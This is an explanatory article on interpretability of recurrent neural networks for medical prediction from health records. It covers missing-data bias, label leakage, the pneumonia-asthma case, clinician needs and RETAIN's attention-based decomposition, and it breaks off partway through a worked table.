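# Interpreting recurrent neural networks for medical prediction: showing clinicians the patterns of illness a model has learned

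## Recurrent networks, patient records and the hidden state

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is a model that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. In medicine, the sequence is a patient's record. Researchers train these networks on the histories of thousands of past patients, then use them to estimate a new patient's chance of an event such as heart failure, kidney injury, readmission or death. The running summary is a list of numbers called the hidden state, and whatever the network uses from the patient's past has to pass through it.

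The numbers in the hidden state have no labels, so a clinician who sees a predicted risk of 36% cannot look there for an entry for fluid overload. Interpretability researchers try to explain such predictions either by tracing them back to particular entries in the record or by working out which patterns of illness the network has come to represent. This aim is about as old as the use of recurrent networks on intensive care data. *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lipton, Elkan and colleagues, 2015) ends with a plan to "better expose patterns of health and illness to clinical users" and to use the network's internal vectors to search for similar patients.

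### What a patient record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is a time-stamped history of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, procedures, measurements and notes. Researchers usually give it to a recurrent network in one of two forms.

In outpatient care, the natural unit is the visit. *Doctor AI* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2015) used the records of 263,706 primary care patients of Sutter Health, a Californian medical group. It represented each visit as a vector with one position for every diagnosis, drug and procedure code, set to 1 if the visit produced that code and 0 if not. There were almost 40,000 codes and the average visit produced about three, so nearly every position was 0.

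Intensive care produces measurements instead. Lipton and colleagues used 10,401 stays at Children's Hospital Los Angeles, with 13 variables such as heart rate, blood glucose, blood pH and urine output. They divided each stay into hours and averaged the values staff had recorded for each variable within the hour. A three-day stay becomes 72 vectors of 13 numbers.

Most of the experiments in this field use MIMIC, a public family of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the latest generation, which holds measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text notes. The current release covers roughly 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database through a chatbot. MIMIC's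 popularity makes results easier to compare, but many findings about clinical models rest on data from one hospital.

Entries in both forms of record are irregularly spaced. The gap between visits in the Sutter data averaged 76 days, and Choi and colleagues gave their network the time since the last visit as an extra input. In intensive care, nurses chart heart rate about once an hour, while a glucose test needs a blood draw and happens about once a day, so the hourly grid has many missing values. The simplest way to fill them is to carry the last value forward, or to use a normal value if nobody measured the variable.

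That repair loses information, because a missing test usually reflects somebody's decision not to order it. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival three years later, whatever the result. They compared the timing of the order (hour, weekday, frequency) with the test result for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor of survival for 118 of them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that testing becomes more frequent as disease gets worse, so the direction of the association is often easy to guess.

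Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, recorded which values were missing by adding a second input for every variable, set to 1 when the value was a filled-in guess and 0 when it was a real measurement. A linear model can use this flag only to substitute, in effect, one fixed number for every missing reading of a variable, regardless of the patient's other data. A recurrent network can combine the flag with data from the preceding hours, so a missing heart rate can affect the prediction differently when a patient has gone for a walk than in an emergency.

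Hospital coders assign diagnosis codes mainly for reimbursement, typically after discharge and without recording when the doctor reached the diagnosis, as *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains. A model can legitimately use codes from earlier visits, but codes from the current stay usually don't exist yet when the prediction is needed.

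### Reading a record step by step

Write $x_t$ for the input at step $t$ (one visit, or one hour) and $h_t$ for the hidden state after that step. The basic recurrent update is

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The function $f$ computes the new state from the old state and the new input, and it is the same at every step. A final layer turns the state into a prediction. For a single outcome, the prediction is usually $\hat{y}_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + c)$, where $w$ is a list of weights, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the weights, including those inside $f$, to make the predictions match what happened to past patients.

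An invented network with only two hidden numbers, $a$ and $b$, shows what this looks like. Its update is

$$a_t = \tanh(0.8\,a_{t-1} + 0.5\,b_{t-1} + u)$$
$$b_t = \tanh(-0.4\,a_{t-1} + 0.6\,b_{t-1} + v)$$

where tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1 and the pair $(u, v)$ depends on the code recorded at the visit: (0.5, −0.3) for hypertension, (0.4, 0.6) for diabetes, (0.3, 0.9) for breathlessness. The predicted risk of heart failure is $\sigma(3a_t + 2b_t - 4)$. Both numbers start at zero, and a patient comes in three times.

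| Visit | New code | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hypertension | 0.46 | −0.29 | 4% |
| 2 | Diabetes | 0.55 | 0.24 | 13% |
| 3 | Breathlessness | 0.70 | 0.68 | 36% |

By the third visit, the hypertension code is no longer in the input. Only its effect on $a$ and $b$ remains, mixed with the effects of later inputs.

This plain kind of network rewrites its whole state at every step, so it tends to lose early findings. That matters in medicine because symptoms can be delayed. Lipton and colleagues give the example of acute respiratory distress syndrome, whose symptoms may appear only 24 to 48 hours after the lung injury, which means 24 to 48 rewrites on an hourly grid. The two common remedies, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), add gates. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers to control how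 much of each passes through. The network computes the gate at each step from the current input and the previous state.

In the GRU version that Choi and colleagues used, the network first computes a candidate for the new state. An update gate $z$ then blends old and new:

$$h_t = z_t \circ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \circ \tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate and $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. If one entry of the old state is 0.8, the candidate is −0.2 and the gate is 0.9, the new entry is 0.70, which is close to the old value. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate. The LSTM keeps a separate internal memory and has three gates. The forget gate scales down the old memory, the input gate scales the new material before it is added, and the output gate controls how much of the memory appears in the hidden state at that step.

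### Why the hidden state is hard to read

Logistic regression, which is widely used for clinical risk scores, is the usual standard of readability. It gives each input one coefficient, which means the same thing for every patient. If breathlessness has a coefficient of 1.1, it multiplies the odds of heart failure by about three, whatever else the record contains, unless the modeller has added interaction terms by hand.

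The two-number network above has no such figure. For the patient in the table, the breathlessness visit multiplied the odds by 3.7, but for a patient with no earlier visits, the same code multiplies them by ten. Reversing the order of the three visits, so that breathlessness comes first and hypertension last, also changes the final risk, from 36% to 16%. The number $b$ has no medical name either. Hypertension lowers it, diabetes and breathlessness raise it, and a high previous value of $a$ lowers it.

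Real networks do this with far more numbers; Choi and colleagues gave theirs a hidden state of 2,000. In this arrangement, usually called a distributed representation, each medical fact is spread over many numbers, and each number helps represent many facts. Weng and Szolovits (2019), in *Representation Learning for Electronic Health Records*, describe how it places similar inputs close together in a compact space, which helps with prediction and with finding similar cases. But inspecting units one by one may reveal little. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of methods for sequence models, caution that groups of neurons carry the meaning in a network's higher layers, rather than single neurons.

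Training rewards only accurate predictions, so a hidden state that sorts patients into recognisable syndromes scores no better than a disorganised one that predicts equally well. Weng and Szolovits add that a representation trained for one task is biased towards that task. A network trained only to predict death may not separate two diseases with the same death rate, even though doctors would easily tell them apart.

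Logistic regression is not always much easier to interpret than a recurrent network. To bring it closer to their LSTM's performance, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel had to build 1,040 features by hand, including how often each variable switched between measured and missing in the first twelve hours. Each feature has a coefficient, but a clinician probably could not make sense of the full list, and the researchers ask whether a linear model that needs so many hand-built features is still the more interpretable choice.

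People who ask for an explanation of such a network may want to know why it made a single prediction, such as why it predicted 36% for this patient and which visits led to that figure. Or they may want to know what the network has learned overall, for example that some direction in its hidden state tracks failing kidneys across thousands of patients. Shickel and Rashidi draw a similar distinction between methods that point back to elements of one input sequence and methods that examine what the parts of a trained network respond to. Neither kind of explanation can replace the other. For example, a list of the five most influential codes for one patient doesn't show whether the network would treat the next patient the same way.

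An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the prediction actually depends on, and plausible if it looks medically sensible to a clinician. Suppose a model predicts death largely from the fact that someone ordered blood tests at three in the morning, but its explanation highlights an abnormal creatinine, a marker of kidney function. A nephrologist would find that explanation plausible, but it would not be faithful. An explanation that highlighted the hour of the order would be faithful, though it would look odd. Real models could behave this way, since Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of orders does predict survival. Asking doctors whether an explanation looks right therefore tests only its plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the network and measuring what happens to the prediction.

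### How researchers score the predictions

Papers in this field often report two scores. Suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest to lowest risk, and the two who die are ranked first and fourth.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model ranks the patient who died higher. Two patients died and eight survived, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. Of the two who died, the one ranked first outranks all eight survivors and the one ranked fourth outranks six, so the AUROC is (8 + 6)/16, or 0.875. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

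The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) reflects how many false alarms come with the true ones. We go down the list and, at each death, calculate the share of patients so far who have died, which is 1 out of 1 at first place and 2 out of 4 at fourth. The average of these shares, 0.75, is the usual estimate of the AUPRC. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) explains that the AUPRC runs from the prevalence of the outcome, here 0.2, up to 1, rather than starting at 0.5.

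Replacing each survivor with ten identical ones makes death rarer. The AUROC stays at 0.875, but the AUPRC drops to 0.55 because twenty survivors are now ranked between the two deaths. This sensitivity is why many researchers prefer the AUPRC for rare outcomes. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) made an early and explicit case for using precision-recall plots on unbalanced data. That preference is now disputed. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed mathematically that the AUPRC is not generally better for comparing models when outcomes are rare, and that it can favour improvements in patient groups where the outcome is more common over improvements in other groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guidance paper,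 recommends the AUROC and lists the AUPRC as inadvisable. The AUPRC is still informative about false alarms if it is reported with the prevalence, since an AUPRC of 0.3 is poor when a quarter of patients have the outcome but impressive when one in a hundred does.

Neither score shows what a model relied on. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict death during a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV, using only the diagnosis codes from that stay. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976. Among its strongest predictors were the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which would not have been available in time to make a prediction. They also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted same-stay outcomes from MIMIC data and found that 37 had used diagnosis codes from the same stay as inputs.

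Missing values are a subtler case. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel trained an LSTM to predict 128 diagnoses using only flags for which measurements were missing. Its micro-averaged AUROC, which pools all patients and diagnoses, was 0.841, compared with 0.873 for the best network, which used both flags and measurements. Ranking diagnoses by how common they are, without looking at the patient, already scores 0.713. The pattern of testing was still enough to achieve most of the improvement over that baseline. For end-stage kidney disease, the flags alone (0.90) beat the measurements alone (0.85), though the stated base rate implies only about 25 affected children in the test set. A network like this may be relying on doctors' suspicions as much as on the patient's physiology, and its accuracy is not enough to tell which.

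### From the first clinical networks to 2026

The 2015 study by Lipton and colleagues was the first to test LSTMs on this kind of intensive care data. Their best LSTM had a micro-averaged AUROC of 0.8560, barely above the 0.8551 of an ordinary neural network that used features designed by experts. A plain LSTM without the training refinements reached only 0.8241. The refinement that helped most was training the network to give the correct diagnoses at every hour and not just at the end, which gave it a correction at each step. People were impressed that the LSTM achieved its score from the raw hourly values, without an expert deciding which summaries to compute. This also makes the LSTM harder to interpret because, unlike the experts' features, the ones it learns have no names.

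*Doctor AI* followed within weeks and applied the method to outpatient codes. At each visit, the network predicted the diagnoses and drug classes of the next one. Its top 30 predictions included 79.6% of the diagnoses that followed. Because chronic illness is repetitive, a baseline that used no learning and only repeated the patient's most frequent past codes reached 71.7%. The network was still clearly better, and the gap was similar for the top ten predictions, at 64.3% against 56.6%.

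Choi and colleagues also made an early attempt to see how their network behaved. They invented two patients, one with 200 visits for hypertension and one with 200 visits for Klinefelter's syndrome, a rare chromosomal condition. The predictions for the hypertension patient soon narrowed to a specific set of diseases, while those for the Klinefelter's patient stayed diffuse and consisted mostly of codes that are common in all patients. The test showed that the network had little specific to predict about a rare disease, but it examined only the network's predictions, not its hidden state.

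Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, applied the approach to 216,221 hospital stays at two American academic centres. They used nearly the entire record, including free-text notes at one centre. Twenty-four hours after admission, their system predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.95 at one centre and 0.93 at the other, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for an expanded version of a standard warning score. To catch 80% of deaths at the first centre, staff would have had to check about seven patients per true case with the system, compared with fourteen with the warning score.

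These figures come from combining the outputs of three models, only one of which was an LSTM, so they do not measure the LSTM alone, although people often cite them as a triumph for recurrent networks. The paper's main example of an explanation uses the chart of a woman with metastatic breast cancer and highlights the words and drug orders behind a high predicted risk of death. The team produced those highlights from separate attention-based networks, each trained on one type of data, and not from the combined system. The highlights are plausible, but it is an open question whether they faithfully explain the predictions of the combined system, which scored 0.95.

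Since then the field has mostly moved to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer lets every event in the record interact directly with every other, instead of compressing the past into a single running state. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) is typical of current practice. It presents a transformer pretrained on records from a dataset of 75 million patients and compares it mainly with other pretrained models. The comparisons also include a recurrent network, RETAIN, a 2016 model designed to be readable, which Du and colleagues describe as predicting less well than attention-based models. Transformers also have a memory limit. This one takes at most 512 events or five years of history and drops the oldest events when a record is longer.

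State-space models, of which Mamba (2023) is the best known, have meanwhile revived the recurrent idea. Like an LSTM, they carry a fixed-size state forward through the sequence, but their update is designed so that training can process long sequences efficiently. This state is also an unlabelled vector. The transformer of Du and colleagues needed a separate method, applied after training, to link its predictions to events in the record. The move away from LSTMs and GRUs has therefore changed where one has to look for the learned patterns, but it has not made them interpretable.

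## Why clinicians ask to see what a model has learned

The standard example of a dangerous pattern in a medical model comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project. Researchers from several institutions trained models to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team also tested a less accurate system that learned if-then rules, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

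Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but when the team asked the doctors on the project about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. The models' inputs covered medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed, so the benefit of intensive care appeared in the models as a benefit of asthma.

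### Why the test scores gave no warning

Researchers normally test a model on records from patients they held out of training. In this case, the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care and tended to survive, so a model that rated them as low risk did well on the test.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 20% of asthmatic patients would die at home but only 6% die with intensive care. A model that predicts 6% for asthmatic patients matches the held-out records exactly. If a hospital sends 1,000 of these patients home because their predicted risk is below average, 200 of them die instead of 60. Correcting the model in advance, by raising its prediction for these patients to 20%, would have made its test score worse.

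The team decided that the neural networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one coefficient. They also knew ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatic patients. They worried mainly about patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

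The team saw the asthma pattern in the rules and inferred that the more accurate neural networks must have learned it from the same data. Nobody found it inside a network, but people often retell the story as a discovery about a black box, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) do in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers.

### What a readable model made possible

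Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j,k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each $f_{jk}$ is a surface for a pair of inputs. The model had 46 curves and ten surfaces. The curves can bend to fit the data, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression, but a clinician can still view each one as a graph. For example, a fever above 41.5°C adds about one point to the sum, which would raise a patient's risk of death from 10% to 23%.

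The GA2M had an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. Caruana later said the GA2M performed as well as the best of the old neural networks on these data.

The graph for asthma showed the same lowered risk. A clinician who saw this could ask how hospitals had treated these patients, then edit the model by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the overall predicted death rate. The model also predicted lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that treatment explained these too, but wanted to investigate before removing either term.

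If hospitals nearly always gave asthmatic patients intensive care, the records can't show how these patients would have fared without it, so an expert who redraws the graph has to supply the number from judgement. Deleting the asthma variable before training isn't safe either, because the model could still learn much of the pattern from related inputs, such as wheezing. Caruana advises keeping variables like asthma in the data and editing the model after training.

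Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the pattern, because asthmatic patients who receive that care do die less often. The pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the forecast to decide who receives the care.

### What ten clinicians asked for

The pneumonia researchers could study their models before any patient was at risk, but a doctor who receives an alert during a shift may have only minutes to assess it. In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. Half were senior and half were in residency training. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included an imaginary case. For the intensive care clinicians, the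 case was an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians considered a patient who seemed generally well but whom a model had ranked as high risk.

The clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant variables influenced a prediction, both for the individual patient and for patients in general. They wanted to compare the prediction with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. But a variable can be important to a model and still not be worth showing. For instance, highlighting a patient's age doesn't help if staff would do the same thing for a patient of any age.

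In intensive care, clinicians also wanted to see what change in the patient had led to the prediction. A recurrent network is designed to track such changes, but a list of important variables doesn't show them. A doctor who sees blood pressure on the list can't tell whether it has been low all week or has dropped in the last hour.

Many clinicians worried about alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to tune out a system that interrupts them too often. They regarded a measure of the model's certainty as a kind of explanation, and suggested the system could stay silent unless it was very certain. They were less interested in explanations that would not affect their next step, such as checking on the patient or ordering a test. They thought seeing similar past patients could help with a difficult diagnosis, but had little use for it under time pressure.

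The clinicians did not expect perfect accuracy, and would accept errors if they could see why the model had made them, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history. Whether they kept using a tool would depend heavily on whether it had been right about their own patients.

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran a small exploratory study at one children's hospital. They chose people who already knew about clinical machine learning, some of whom took part in research on it. The participants were asked about hypothetical tools, and their answers are a guide to what clinicians think would help them. Trials are needed to find out whether such explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

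### What an explanation is for

These requests combine several purposes, and an explanation that serves one of them can fail at another.

To catch a bad pattern before a model goes into use, reviewers need a view of the whole model, including patterns that nobody thought to look for. The view must be faithful to the model and show whether each input raises or lowers the risk. Reviewers can spend hours reading it. Careful reading of the GA2M's graph for heart rate, for example, exposed a gap in the data. The model did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, which seemed odd until Caruana and colleagues discovered that the data contained no rates in that range. The recorded heart rate was zero for 91% of patients, because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

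To judge a single alert, a doctor needs something quicker and specific to the patient. Rajkomar and colleagues describe a woman with metastatic breast cancer who died ten days after admission. Their system had put her risk of death at 19.9%, while the standard warning score put it at 9.3%. The items the system highlighted included fluid and infection around her lungs, her antibiotics and a nursing record of a high risk of pressure ulcers. A doctor could check these in a minute or two, but they do not show why the system's estimate was 20% rather than 9%. The doctor would also want to know what information was missing and how often the system is wrong about similar patients.

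To choose an action, clinicians need to know about cause and effect, which an explanation of a predictive model does not normally show. In the pneumonia data, patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well. Cancelling the test would lower a patient's predicted risk but would not make them any safer. *To explain or not to explain*, a paper on clinical decision support, raises the concern that clinicians may mistake such associations for causes.

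The Toronto clinicians saw explanation largely as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* links this purpose to legal liability and a patient's informed choice, and recommends that physicians be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. A plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model reached its output is particularly harmful here, because the patient who hears it cannot check it.

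The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, the Act was amended this year, applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028. The amendments include simplification measures that Parliament approved in June. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), says these help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The EU's older data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Rudin (2018) quotes that clause in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and objects that it is unclear whether an explanation given under the law must be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

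Finally, researchers may hope to learn something about disease, which requires a pattern to be true of patients in general and not just of one model. The GA2M's risk curve for age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggested that the first might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second might be an artefact or arise because doctors treat people over 85 differently. They proposed retraining on other samples to see whether the second jump persisted.

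### Explain, validate or simplify

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that explanations of single cases cannot provide the reassurance people want, and that people should rely on thorough validation instead. According to the summary of their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanations can help describe a model's overall behaviour, but a user looking at one case often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and relies on intuition. If a heat map highlights the kidney in a scan, the model may have responded to something in that area other than the kidney the doctor sees.

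The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a 2020 talk in which Ghassemi made a related case. In Ghassemi's research, medical experts rated advice as less reliable when they believed it came from an AI, yet it influenced their decisions just as much. Ghassemi also cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula. Ghassemi concluded that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, and that explanations are best used for auditing models. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports on an article by Babic and colleagues, who call the false sense of insight that explanations can give "ersatz understanding".

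Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, also distrusts explanations but proposes a different remedy, using models that people can read directly. Many explanation methods build a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. If it is wrong for one patient in ten, a doctor can't know whether the current patient is one of them. Highlighting has a different weakness, which is that it shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, a photograph of a dog, the highlighted evidence for "Siberian husky" covers nearly the same area as the evidence for "transverse flute".

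A statement about a model can be incomplete and still be true, which weakens the argument about imitation. If someone deletes asthma from a patient's record, runs the network again and sees the predicted risk rise from 6% to 11%, they have learned an exact fact about the network, though it leaves out nearly everything else the network does. Later experiments measure how often popular methods get even such partial facts right.

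Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. For structured data with meaningful inputs, Rudin finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data are carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the results and correcting the data. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require developers to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

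Much depends on whether the inputs are "meaningful". The 46 pneumonia inputs already were, but a raw hourly record is not, which is why Lipton, Kale and Wetzel had to build so many features by hand for their logistic regression. Rajkomar and colleagues found a large gap between their system and a 28-factor warning score, but a readable model that used the whole record might have done much better than that score, so the result doesn't settle whether such a model could match their system.

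Cinà and colleagues accept many of the criticisms and advise using a simple, readable model whenever possible. They reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that the problem with single cases mostly affects images. Unlike a pixel, body mass index and glucose mean something by themselves, so a clinician can judge whether it is sensible for a prediction to depend on them. They call the choice between explanation and validation a "false dichotomy" because developers can do both, and argue that explanations can help researchers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial.

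In their 2022 preprint, Cinà, Röber and colleagues called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" and said that explainability techniques already led developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing. In the more cautious published version, they called it "a useful tool" and said that models "may be discarded" this way. Cinà worked part-time for Pacmed, a medical AI company, during the research.

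### How the arguments fare on the pneumonia case

The asthma pattern would have been hard to detect through validation alone. The held-out test did not reveal it, and a test at a second hospital would not have either if doctors there also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the model's advice could have revealed it, but only if the trial included enough asthmatic patients to analyse separately, and only after some of them had been sent home and died. So Cinà and colleagues are right that inspecting a model can prevent harm that validation would detect too late.

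The case gives much less support to explanations of single predictions. The pattern appeared as a general rule, during the kind of audit that Ghassemi recommends. Suppose instead that a hospital had used the neural network and shown a list of influential inputs beside each score. If the list showed that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk, a doctor would probably have objected, as Cinà and colleagues would expect. If it showed only that asthma was important, the doctor might well have been reassured, because asthma is a risk factor. If the system displayed explanations only with high-risk alerts, the doctor would have seen none, because the network would have rated the patient as low risk.

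Rudin's approach does best here, since the readable model exposed the problem and could be repaired, with no loss of accuracy. But someone still has to read the model, and the 1990s team didn't recognise the patterns for lung disease and chest pain even though the logistic regression they chose was also readable. It is unclear whether its coefficients showed those patterns. Larger models are also harder to read. When Caruana and colleagues applied their method to hospital readmissions, with 3,956 inputs, the model had more than 4,000 terms. It was about as accurate as the best unreadable method, but they did not try to examine it in full, and presented the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients.

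A recurrent network is harder to correct than a GA2M, which has an asthma term that a clinician can find and redraw. The hidden state of an LSTM has no separate entry for asthma, so correcting what the network has learned about asthma would mean first finding where that knowledge is, or designing the network so that each visit and code contributes separately to the prediction.

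## RETAIN: attention weights that break a prediction into visits and codes

*RETAIN* (Choi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2016) introduced a recurrent network that assigns a number to every code at every visit. These numbers add up to the network's risk score, much as the terms of a logistic regression do, but the network also takes the order of the visits into account. It predicted heart failure about as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network.

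RETAIN relies on attention weights, which are numbers a model computes to set how much each part of its input counts. Usually, a recurrent network reads the sequence of visits, and the model applies the weights to the network's hidden states. These weights don't help a clinician much, because the hidden state at the fifth visit contains traces of the first four, so a large weight on the fifth could reflect something that happened at the second. Choi and colleagues instead designed RETAIN so that its recurrent networks compute only the weights, which the model applies to simple summaries of single visits.

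### Five steps from record to risk

The first step turns each visit into an embedding, a short vector of numbers. Write $x_j$ for visit $j$, with a 1 for every code on the record of that visit and a 0 for every other code. The embedding is

$$v_j = W_{emb}\,x_j$$

The matrix $W_{emb}$ has one column for each code, so $v_j$ is the sum of the columns for that visit's codes. In the heart failure model, each column held 128 numbers.

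In the second step, a recurrent network reads the embeddings backwards, from the latest visit to the earliest. At each visit it produces a hidden state $g_j$ and a score $e_j = w_\alpha \cdot g_j + b_\alpha$. The softmax function turns the scores into visit weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_l \exp(e_l)}$$

The visit weights are positive and add up to 1, so more weight for one visit means less for the others. With two visits, scores of 0 and 1.39 give weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

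The third step uses another recurrent network, which also runs backwards. From its hidden state $h_j$ it computes the variable weights:

$$\beta_j = \tanh(W_\beta h_j + b_\beta)$$

Each $\beta_j$ is a vector as long as the embedding, with entries between −1 and 1. Despite their name, the variable weights multiply the entries of the embedding, not the codes directly. A negative entry reverses the sign of the number it multiplies, so the same code can raise the predicted risk at one visit and lower it at another.

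The fourth step combines the visits into a single vector, and the fifth turns that vector into a risk:

$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(\beta_j \circ v_j)$$
$$\hat{y} = \sigma(W c + b)$$

As before, $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $W$ is a row of output weights and $b$ is a constant.

Choi and colleagues ran the networks backwards partly to imitate a doctor, who starts with the patient's current state and works back through the record. Another, practical reason is that when a new visit arrives, the networks start from it and recompute the weights of every earlier visit. A network that ran forwards would give the first visit the same score $e_1$ and the same $\beta_1$ whatever happened to the patient later.

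The basic version receives the visits in order but without their dates. When Choi and colleagues also gave the two recurrent networks the time since the first visit, on a logarithmic scale, the AUROC for predicting heart failure rose by only 0.003.

### Splitting the score among the codes

The log-odds of the outcome, which is the score before the logistic function, is $b + Wc$. Substituting the fourth step and then the first gives

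$$b + W\sum_j \alpha_j \Big(\beta_j \circ \sum_k x_{j,k}\,W_{emb}[:,k]\Big)$$

where $W_{emb}[:,k]$ is the column for code $k$, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if code $k$ appears at visit $j$. Multiplying by $\beta_j$, scaling by $\alpha_j$ and applying $W$ all distribute over a sum, so the inner sum can move to the front:

$$b + \sum_j \sum_k \omega_{j,k}, \qquad \omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\,W\big(\beta_j \circ W_{emb}[:,k]\big)\,x_{j,k}$$

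The number $\omega_{j,k}$ is the contribution of code $k$ at visit $j$. The contributions and the constant add up exactly to the log-odds.

The split is exact because the embedding is linear. If the network first passed each visit through a tanh function, there would be no such formula. For example, if two codes at one visit had entries of 1.0 and 0.8, the tanh of their sum would be 0.95, but their separate tanh values, 0.76 and 0.66, would add up to about 1.43. There is no single correct way to divide the 0.95 between the two codes. Choi and colleagues mention that a multilayer network could produce the embeddings instead, but the formula would then not hold in general.

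### Deleting a code is a different question

An invented patient with two visits shows how the formula works. Visit 1 has a code for a skin disorder, and visit 2 has codes for dysrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat) and heart valve disease. The two-entry embeddings are (0.1, 0.5) for skin disorder, (1.0, 0.2) for dysrhythmia and (0.8, −0.4) for valve disease. The networks produce visit weights of 0.2 and 0.8, with $\beta_1 = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $\beta_2 = (0.9, 0.1)$. The output weights are $W = (2, 1)$ and the constant is −1.5.

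| Code | Embedding times $\beta$ | After applying $W$ | Visit weight | Contribution |
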